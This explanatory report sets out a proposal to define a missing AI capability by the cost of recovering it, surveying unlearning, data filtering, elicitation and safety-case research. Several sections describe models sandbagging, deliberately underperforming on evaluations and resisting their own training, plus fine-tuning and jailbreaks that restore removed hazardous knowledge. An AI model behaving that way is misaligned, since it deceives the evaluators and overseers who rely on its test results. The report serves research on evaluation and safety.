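# Defining a missing AI capability by the cost of recovering it

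## What it means to say that an AI model lacks a skill

Developers of AI models, and the outside bodies that test them, often report that a model lacks some dangerous skill, such as the ability to help a novice produce a biological weapon. They usually base this claim on a low test score. One proposal for making such claims more exact is to read them as claims about cost, meaning how much data, computing power, expertise and effort it would take to give the model the skill.

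Two models from one research project show why a test score alone does little to establish that a model lacks a skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of keeping dangerous biology out of language models of the same size and design. One model was trained on all the text, including the relevant biology. The researchers then applied circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. For another model, they removed the relevant documents before training, so it saw almost none of the material. They tested both on WMDP-Bio, a public proxy test, meaning that its questions are close to bioweapons work but not hazardous themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

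Both models scored at or near that level. The filtered model got 24% when it rated each answer separately and about 35% when it saw all four options together. The circuit-broken model did somewhat worse than the filtered one when it saw the options together and somewhat better when it rated them separately. The untreated model got only 43% with the options together and 36% with them separate, so it didn't have much skill to lose.

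Further training quickly restored the circuit-broken model's score, even when the training text was Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the biology papers themselves.

Researchers dispute how much of that resistance comes from the filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released filtered model and its untreated sibling. After a preparatory change that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers exactly as they were, the filtered model learned the material about as fast as the untreated one. The same kind of change could also make the untreated model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Their runs lasted only 293 training updates, and they did not test the circuit-broken model. The contrast between the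 two low scorers therefore stands for now, but the evidence for it is weaker than when *Deep Ignorance* came out.

### Weights, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large and varied body of text. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond appropriately to users. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning is fine-tuning in which the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises others.

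Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights each and were trained on 550 billion tokens, at about 4.2 million tokens a step, for about 131,000 steps.

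Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb puts the compute of a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found a factor of 8.32 for their own runs, mostly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory:

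8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ weights) × (5.50 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP

That took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small amount of compute by industry standards. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about three thousand times as much.

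Steps are an unreliable unit for comparing experiments because batch sizes vary. A fine-tuning step in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments covered at most 33,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of a pretraining step. The 10,000 steps of further training mentioned above therefore come to about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the number the model had already been trained on.

It also matters who holds the weights. With closed weights, the model stays on the developer's computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can monitor them, block them or withdraw the model. Anyone can download open weights and fine-tune the model at will, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal activity that alters what it will do or can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI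 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Closed weights reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the programming interface.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe what the model is, how the developer built it and how it did in tests. Some companies call it a system card. These documents are where the public usually sees claims that a model lacks a skill.

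### Three ways to get a low score

A model may score badly because it is small or weak. When developers want a model to score badly, they usually use refusal training, unlearning or data filtering.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, often with reinforcement learning, to decline requests on certain subjects. What the model learned in pretraining stays in the weights, and refusal training only changes when the model uses it. Developers of closed models tend to add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers are not part of the model, so anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave them off.

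Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer again starts from a finished model and assembles a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on everything worth keeping. Further training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Some methods run ordinary training in reverse, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting text in the forget set. Others, such as circuit breaking, disrupt the internal activity that this text triggers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between methods intended to remove knowledge and methods intended only to keep it out of the model's output. It presents the second kind as the pragmatic choice, because true removal often requires changing all of the weights, which is hard at scale and may damage the model's other abilities.

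In data filtering, the developer finds material on the subject in the training text and removes it before pretraining starts. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list 6,178 specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A gentler version ran some of them through a small classifier and kept those that seemed harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, blanked out individual tokens and kept the rest of the document. Both approaches require the developer to guess which text teaches the skill. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, point out that even after careful filtering, a model can still learn a subject from the remaining text.

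### Suppression and removal

Refusal training is a clear case of suppression, meaning that the model does not show a skill it could still use. Removal means making the model unable to perform the skill, and data filtering attempts this by never teaching it. Unlearning is also supposed to remove skills, and much of the research on it is about whether it does.

Some policy documents also distinguish between suppressing a capability and lacking it. An earlier report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA defined a class of models by their dangerous capabilities, and included models even if they had safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those capabilities.

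Researchers differ on how strictly to define "removal". *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves the word for methods whose result approximately matches a model retrained with all the forbidden material filtered out. Under that definition, a method that deliberately keeps an ability the model learned from the material may be useful, but it counts as suppression or editing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, instead describes levels of removal. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting. At intermediate levels, the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. At the highest level, even an attacker who has the weights cannot recover it. Achieving this is an open challenge, according to the survey.

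How fast a skill comes back with training may not be enough to show whether a model lacked it. In one experiment, researchers edited a model to stop it from producing a secret it had memorised and then trained it on the secret again. With one type of edit, the secret came back after a single training step, called a gradient step. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which reports the experiment, concludes, "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed." The researchers also had other evidence for this, because they could read the secret from the model's internal activity with a probe all along.

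Fast recovery does not generally show that a model already had the knowledge, though, because the model may instead have been well placed to learn it. Rosati and colleagues built a simple mathematical model whose internal representation carries no information about the right answers, yet the model learns them in one step.

Some methods are hard to classify as either removal or suppression. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of pretraining, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and at regular intervals during pretraining they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the filtered text. They call this suppression, but the model never learned from that text in the normal way, so it had no finished skill to hide. The treatment also made medical knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone did. This result is difficult to place in a scheme that ranks removal above suppression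 by definition.

### The proposal

The proposal defines a missing capability by what it would take to recover it, without settling what is in the model's weights. A developer who now writes "this model cannot do X" would instead write "this model cannot do X, unless someone spends at least this much". That amount is the recovery cost. It covers data, compute, expertise and elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training.

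Both models in the opening example score at or near chance on WMDP-Bio, but they differ in what it would take to change that. The circuit-broken model stays there unless someone trains it a little further, even on encyclopedia articles. Raising the filtered model's score would take much more, if the original measurements hold up, because someone would have to collect a large body of specialist papers and train the model on them at length. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, which is roughly what a search tool supplies. A measure that counts only training tokens would miss this easier route.

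The closest published work to this proposal is *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which says that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". If that is right, an unconditional "cannot" is never strictly true of a model whose weights other people hold, and the useful question is how onerous the work is and for whom. Hardware security raises a similar question. In a talk summarised in USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn discussed protecting devices against three classes of attacker: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations.

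It is hard to show that recovering a skill would cost at least a given amount. If a tester restores the skill for some amount, the recovery cost is no higher than that, but a failed attempt proves much less because someone else may know a cheaper way.

Three kinds of document would change. Evaluation reports, in which testers record how they examined a model and what it scored, would have to state how much effort testers made before recording a low score. An inability argument, which forms all or part of a safety case, holds that a system cannot cause the harm even if people try to make it do so. It would have to specify the level of resources up to which that claim holds. Model cards would have to give the public the figure and its conditions. Casper and colleagues note that cards often leave out even how much data the developer filtered, and that the technical reports for most leading open-weight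 models give no results on tampering.

There are four views of what it means for a model to lack a skill, and not all of them support reporting the cost of recovering it. The first is that a skill is absent if thorough testing cannot bring it out. The second is that a skill is absent only if the weights do not contain it. Applying this second view requires knowing whether fine-tuning draws out a latent ability or teaches a new one, a distinction that Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to make measurable in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The third is the proposal itself, which treats absence as a matter of degree, measured by what it costs to restore the skill. The fourth is the objection that recovery costs fall too fast for any such figure to support a safety claim.

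## First view: a skill is absent if thorough testing cannot bring it out

On this view, a model lacks a skill if competent testers have tried hard to make it show the skill and failed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers largely rely on this reasoning, openly or implicitly, when they assure people that current systems are safe.

This view has several advantages. Harm comes from what a model does for somebody, and tests measure that directly. Testers need tasks, a way to mark the answers and some persistence, but no theory of how weights store knowledge. Anyone who gets the model to perform the skill can also disprove the claim that it is absent, which is a good property for a safety claim.

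Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a fairly careful version of this view in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the skill, so telling a model to act as a professional translator is allowed, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. They concede that this makes absence hard to show, since there may always be a prompt that nobody has found. Their definition also leaves out skills that only fine-tuning would bring out, which matter a great deal once other people have the model's weights. Safety arguments therefore usually add fine-tuning to the test.

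### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. It distinguishes four reasons to think a system is safe: it cannot do the harm (inability), the developer's restrictions stop it (control), it would not do the harm even if it could (trustworthiness), or a credible AI adviser vouches for it (deference). The paper compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond, and in the inability case the robber is an infant.

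The inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nobody restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
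4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the system are.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Failure after fine-tuning shows that a model lacks a skill only if fine-tuning would have brought out the skill had it been there. Clymer and colleagues list four reasons fine-tuning might not bring out a skill the model has. The model may be able to do the task, but by a different method from the one in the demonstrations. The training run may go wrong. The examples may be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training on purpose. The researchers say nobody understands these conditions well.

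They also prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, over reinforcement learning, which can only reward good behaviour that the model happens to produce. A failed reinforcement learning run is therefore weaker evidence that the skill is missing.

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as practical and potentially strong, but weak on "scalability", because a system that could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some developers have already warned that their own evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. The argument works best for models that are well short of dangerous, or that a developer has deliberately kept from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

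### Under-elicitation in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues apply this outline to hacking. They start with the easiest route to serious harm, reasoning that a system that cannot help there is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. Their example is a system that enables a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" can. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a prepared computer system. The developer must then show that a non-expert using the AI system does not reach the apprentice's score.

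A low score is evidence that a skill is absent only if the testers got the best out of the system. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this can fail to happen. In "prosaic" under-elicitation, the testers do not try hard enough. In sandbagging, the model deliberately performs worse than it can.

How hard testers should try to bring out a skill depends on the attacker they are worried about. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated user. For the most capable attackers, the template calls for the best known elicitation methods: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act in many steps, and fine-tuning. Testers should repeat these until the gains tail off, and ideally until nobody knows of a technique that would predictably yield a large improvement.

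Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two remaining problems with their template. First, people who discover better techniques may keep them secret. Second, states may have high-quality data that the evaluators lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Because better demonstrations can produce better performance, a tester's failed fine-tuning run is then poor evidence of what a state could achieve. For both problems, the template uses conservative thresholds, set low enough that some unexpected improvement would still not make the system dangerous.

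Each of these doubts lowers confidence in the conclusion more than one might expect. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-part fragment of the template and found that a reviewer must be 99.3% sure of each part to be 95% sure of the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. This assumes the parts are independent and all necessary, and an argument with several separate lines of support might require less certainty about each part. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure that the testers missed nothing.

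### Tests on models with hidden skills

To find out whether fine-tuning reliably brings out a skill, researchers need models that have the skill but do not show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to unlock the models without the password. Because each model shows its real ability when given the password, they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered.

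Very little training was enough to recover hidden performance when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one worked example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered hidden performance on the others.

Results were worse when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked models often stalled well below their real ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened a published evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning worked only when the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model that could hardly do the subject, so it gave few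 correct answers to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning may be only superficial. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models of 18 million weights on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of examples.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) then built a tougher lock using circuit breaking, the method behind one of the two low scorers in *Deep Ignorance*. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the real ability of both the new models and the ordinary password-locked ones, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked against the new lock. They conclude that testers should fine-tune whenever they can.

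So the fourth premise is fairly well supported if the testers have correct demonstrations of the task. But all of these models were built to have the skill, so the experiments show how often elicitation misses a skill that is present, not whether a tester could tell a model with a hidden skill from one that is merely weak.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this with a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, built from a model with 70 billion weights and trained to imitate one with 8 billion unless a hidden trigger appeared. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

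In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and probe the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. Its stated belief that each model was sandbagging moved as follows:

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
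| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After phase one it said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so its percentages may be exaggerated, but the direction of the errors is clear enough.

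Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test brought out everything Cedar was hiding on that test, and later analysis found the same for Oak. But the demonstration had to come from the same test. Training Oak on other tests did not raise its hacking score, and training the models to stop refusing requests improved none of them. Taylor and colleagues note that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration.

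The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, and it never got round to training Yew. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have judged both correctly if it had done this training. The verdicts therefore depended on how thoroughly the team could test within the 80-hour limit, as well as on the models.

One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, although the trigger showed that Oak had been hiding only 13. Training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was hiding nothing. Evidently fine-tuning improves a model as well as revealing what it was hiding. A higher score after training therefore does not show that the skill was there before, and a tester who assumes it does will wrongly conclude that some models were hiding skills.

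The evidence is thin in places, with only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a trained-in trigger may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

### Models that resist the training

A model that worked against its own training would threaten the fourth premise more directly. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration Hacking* that this is possible with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model generates its own training material, so if it never tries the successful behaviour, there is nothing to reinforce.

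They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. One version passed about 65% of coding tests without the trigger for underperforming and about 20% with it, and reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. A more lightly trained version did recover. In a biology setting modelled on OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models, the model's answers got worse with the trigger present, even though the training rewarded accuracy, but kept improving when the trigger was absent.

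Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid all of this. Ten training steps brought the biology score back up from 80% to 98%, and about 100 restored the coding score. The coding demonstrations came from a smaller model and were filtered to keep only good ones, which suggests that the quality of the examples matters more than the strength of the model that produced them. Jang and colleagues present this as a sanity check, since testers may have no such examples for the skills they worry about most.

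Jang and colleagues audited leading models of the time, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that they can reason about resisting training but do not do so spontaneously. That conclusion seems slightly generous, because when twelve models learned about their supposed training from files in their working environment, an AI judge classed about 18% of responses as deliberate resistance even in the condition with the least information. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the audit.

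Models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which testers told models to hit a target score, and models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. Unprompted underperformance is harder to detect, because it is relative to a true ability that the tester may not know. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this by giving a model a harmless test twice, once with a note presenting it as a test for dangerous capabilities. A lower score with the note suggests that the model is underperforming, even if the tester doesn't know its true ability.

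### The budget inside "thorough"

These results all include quantities: one demonstration or a few hundred, 80 person-hours, ten training steps. The inability argument depends on such quantities but is usually made without them. Clymer and colleagues suggest ruling out hidden skills by checking whether developers can "quickly" fine-tune the system to do the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues tell testers to stop at diminishing returns. Both instructions imply an amount of effort without specifying it.

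Developers know about the gap. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says that evaluators should try about as hard as a motivated bad actor would. It adds that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and that how much elicitation is appropriate is still an open question. Another developer's safety framework ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. Reviewers quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% on this point, and noted that it could include more detail on those resources and on how much compute goes into fine-tuning.

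Even a small amount of computing can improve an agent's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on one H100 chip, with no outside help, to improve a hacking agent built on an open-weight model. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took nearly two thousand times as much chip time. The agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students, rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point.

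Wei and colleagues also compared the kinds of effort that earlier tests had covered. The published tests of OpenAI's o3 allowed for 12 attempts, and those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed for 30. Neither set of tests allowed for an attacker who trains the model on its own successes or has it refine its own prompts and working procedure. Testers can therefore report that a model "failed after thorough testing" after making quite different efforts, and a reader who sees only that conclusion cannot tell which kinds of effort they tried.

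### Safety margins

Defenders of the view reasonably reply that testers do not need to match every attacker if the model is so far from dangerous that no plausible improvement would make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety. They recommend measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system manages only a simple exercise, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and a real attack. Their example of a system with a large margin is GPT-2, a language model that was already old when they wrote and that clever software is unlikely to make catastrophically dangerous.

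The reply works for models that weak. For models closer to the danger line, it depends on the size of the margin, and past guesses at that size have been poor. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which the first reported scores were far too low. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software-vulnerability task. Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the software around the model. A developer who had set the danger line at 50% and seen the 5% score would have wrongly thought the margin ample. On InterCode CTF, the best reported score for GPT-4o was 40%, and five weeks of elicitation raised it to 92%.

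Testers have learned from these 2024 cases. But Petrov and Volkov, who do elicitation professionally, later underestimated what AI agents could do. They set up a hacking contest with 20 challenges that they expected agents to solve about half the time, based on their own agent's results on similar tasks. Four of the seven agents that entered each solved 19 of the challenges.

Effort did not predict the scores very well either. One of those four agents took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17 hours, and a third was an off-the-shelf coding assistant with a suitable prompt. In a second contest, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the off-the-shelf one solved 5, largely because its set-up could not handle the external machines that most of the challenges involved. It is hard to set a margin in test points when the same amount of effort can add almost nothing to a score or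 nearly all of it.

The best version of the reply gives the margin in other units. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case with two buffers, one for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and one for further training with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Once either is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Their hypothetical model took 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, so the training buffer is about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three hundred times the compute used to train a *Deep Ignorance* model. This claim is much better than "failed after thorough testing" because it includes a recovery budget. It suits closed models better than open ones, for which a new safety case would come too late.

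Margins have a further problem when developers have suppressed a skill or tried to remove it. The reply assumes that a model with a low score is far from having the skill. That is plausible for a model that is generally weak, but unlearning trains a model specifically to lower that score, and the score may then recover as easily as it did for the circuit-broken model in *Deep Ignorance*.

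## Second view: a skill is absent if the weights do not contain it

On the second view, a model that never learned a task lacks the skill, while one that learned it and then went through unlearning may still have it, even if both get the same low score.

The case for this view starts from the claim that fine-tuning can either elicit a latent skill, which the model already learned in pretraining, or teach a skill the model never had. Donoway and colleagues point out that both processes can start from the same score and raise it. Teaching requires more from the trainer, who has to supply the substance of the skill rather than only show the model which of its abilities the task calls for. People with few resources may therefore be able to elicit a latent skill, while the barrier to a missing one is higher and more predictable.

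If that is right, this view can rule out every method of extracting a skill, which testing cannot do, because no method can extract information that the weights do not hold. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as training examples, documents in the prompt or the model's own reasoning. On this view, anyone who claims that a skill is absent should say whether recovering it would take elicitation or teaching.

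### Skills under a wrapper

Early evidence that fine-tuning tends to leave old skills in place came from toy models whose contents the researchers knew. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote a simple program directly into the weights of some small transformers and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, the model counted how often a given symbol occurred in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count a different symbol.

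The fine-tuned models had usually kept the original skill, even though their answers no longer showed it. Fine-tuning had added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. In some of the training data, for instance, the two counts always differed by the same number, so a model could keep counting the old symbol and add that number at the end. Deleting a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, and further training on the original task restored it within a few gradient steps. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

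Their paper also explicitly defines a model as containing a skill over a stated range of inputs if a linear probe, a single layer trained to read the model's internal activity, can recover the right answer for every input in that range. An 8-bit adder, for example, contains the skill of addition only for 8-bit numbers.

This works well for counting symbols, but in large models, probes can miss information that is still there. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts internal activity on the unwanted subject. Yet jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, still extract the information.

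### Testing whether unlearning removes facts

Deeb and Roger use a stricter definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols:

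I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to approximate it. They collect independent facts and apply unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, learning some should not help with the others. If the model now answers the held-out questions correctly, those facts must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning only undid whatever was hiding them.

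They ran this mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 628 facts for fine-tuning and holding out 157. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and a version of the WMDP questions with the overlaps removed. They tried RMU, reversed training and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

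For all three methods, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered most of the facts.

The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovered to 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, most of the information had clearly survived.

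A fourth dataset gave a different result. It paired random names with random birth years, so the researchers had to fine-tune the model on these facts before trying to remove them. In the original version, which listed some names twice with different birthdays, the test seemed to recover the facts as usual. After Deeb and Roger corrected the error, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone would score at least 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned.

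Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove, but with only one such dataset, this is a guess. The result does show that an unlearning method can pass the test. It also suggests that developers who try a method on newly taught facts will overrate it.

The test depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to arrange. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. The model was released before the benchmark, so it could not have known the answers. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors still rose significantly, presumably because the questions share patterns that reveal the answers. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check on the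 birthdays they used as test facts, and a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy. This check is harder for facts learned in pretraining, because it needs a capable model that never learned them.

A model that passes the test may still hold the facts. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some would not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 83%.

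The test's biggest limitation for claims about dangerous capabilities is that it applies only to facts. Deeb and Roger say that it does not extend to skills such as coding, because a skill is hard to split into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues offer a measure of how much useful information, in bits, a model takes from its training examples. The measure does not need independent facts. If a skill is latent, the number of bits should be small relative to the improvement.

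A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the correct output, or label, for an example. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is 0 bits if the model is certain of the correct label, and 2 bits if it gives that label a probability of one in four. The loss is also the number of bits needed, on average, to send the label to somebody who has a copy of the model and can use its predictions to compress the message.

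The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on that example's label.
2. Train on the example, move to the next one and repeat, then add up the losses for all *n* examples.
3. Finish training, with more passes through the data if that helps, and measure the final model's average loss on fresh test examples.
4. Multiply the test loss by *n* and subtract it from the total in step 2.

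The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = [ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)] − n × L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ is the input of example *i* and yᵢ is its label. The starting weights are θ₀, the weights after *i* examples are θᵢ, and the final weights are θ*. The loss on a single example is ℓ, and L_test is the average loss on the test examples.

The bracket is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who starts with the same model and trains it in step with the sender. The subtracted term is the number of bits still needed to send *n* labels with the finished model, so it covers whatever the model never learned to predict. The difference is the information the weights gained from the examples that helps with new cases.

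Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2.0 bits per label, and finish at 0.2 bits. Model A's loss is 1.8 bits above its final level on the first question, 1.0 on the second, 0.4 on the third and zero after that. Its losses add up to 203.2 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits leaves an EDL of 3.2 bits.

Model B closes the same gap evenly over the 1,000 questions, so its loss is on average 0.9 bits above its final value. Its recorded losses add up to about 1,100 bits, and its EDL is about 900. The two models have the same starting and final losses, but B took in nearly 300 times as much information.

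Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. Model A's figure falls from 0.032 bits per example at 100 questions to 0.0032 at 1,000, while model B's rises from about 0.09 to 0.9. They treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation, since the model learns nothing new from further examples, and an early rise as a sign of teaching.

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise by modeling a task as many separate concepts, each of which the learner must see at least once. With 100 concepts, EDL per example rises until the learner has seen about 179 examples, then falls. This pattern can be harder to see in real data because models often learn the answer format before the task, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.

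If the labels are random, a model can learn nothing from them that helps on new examples. The expected EDL is then zero, as it should be, however long training lasts.

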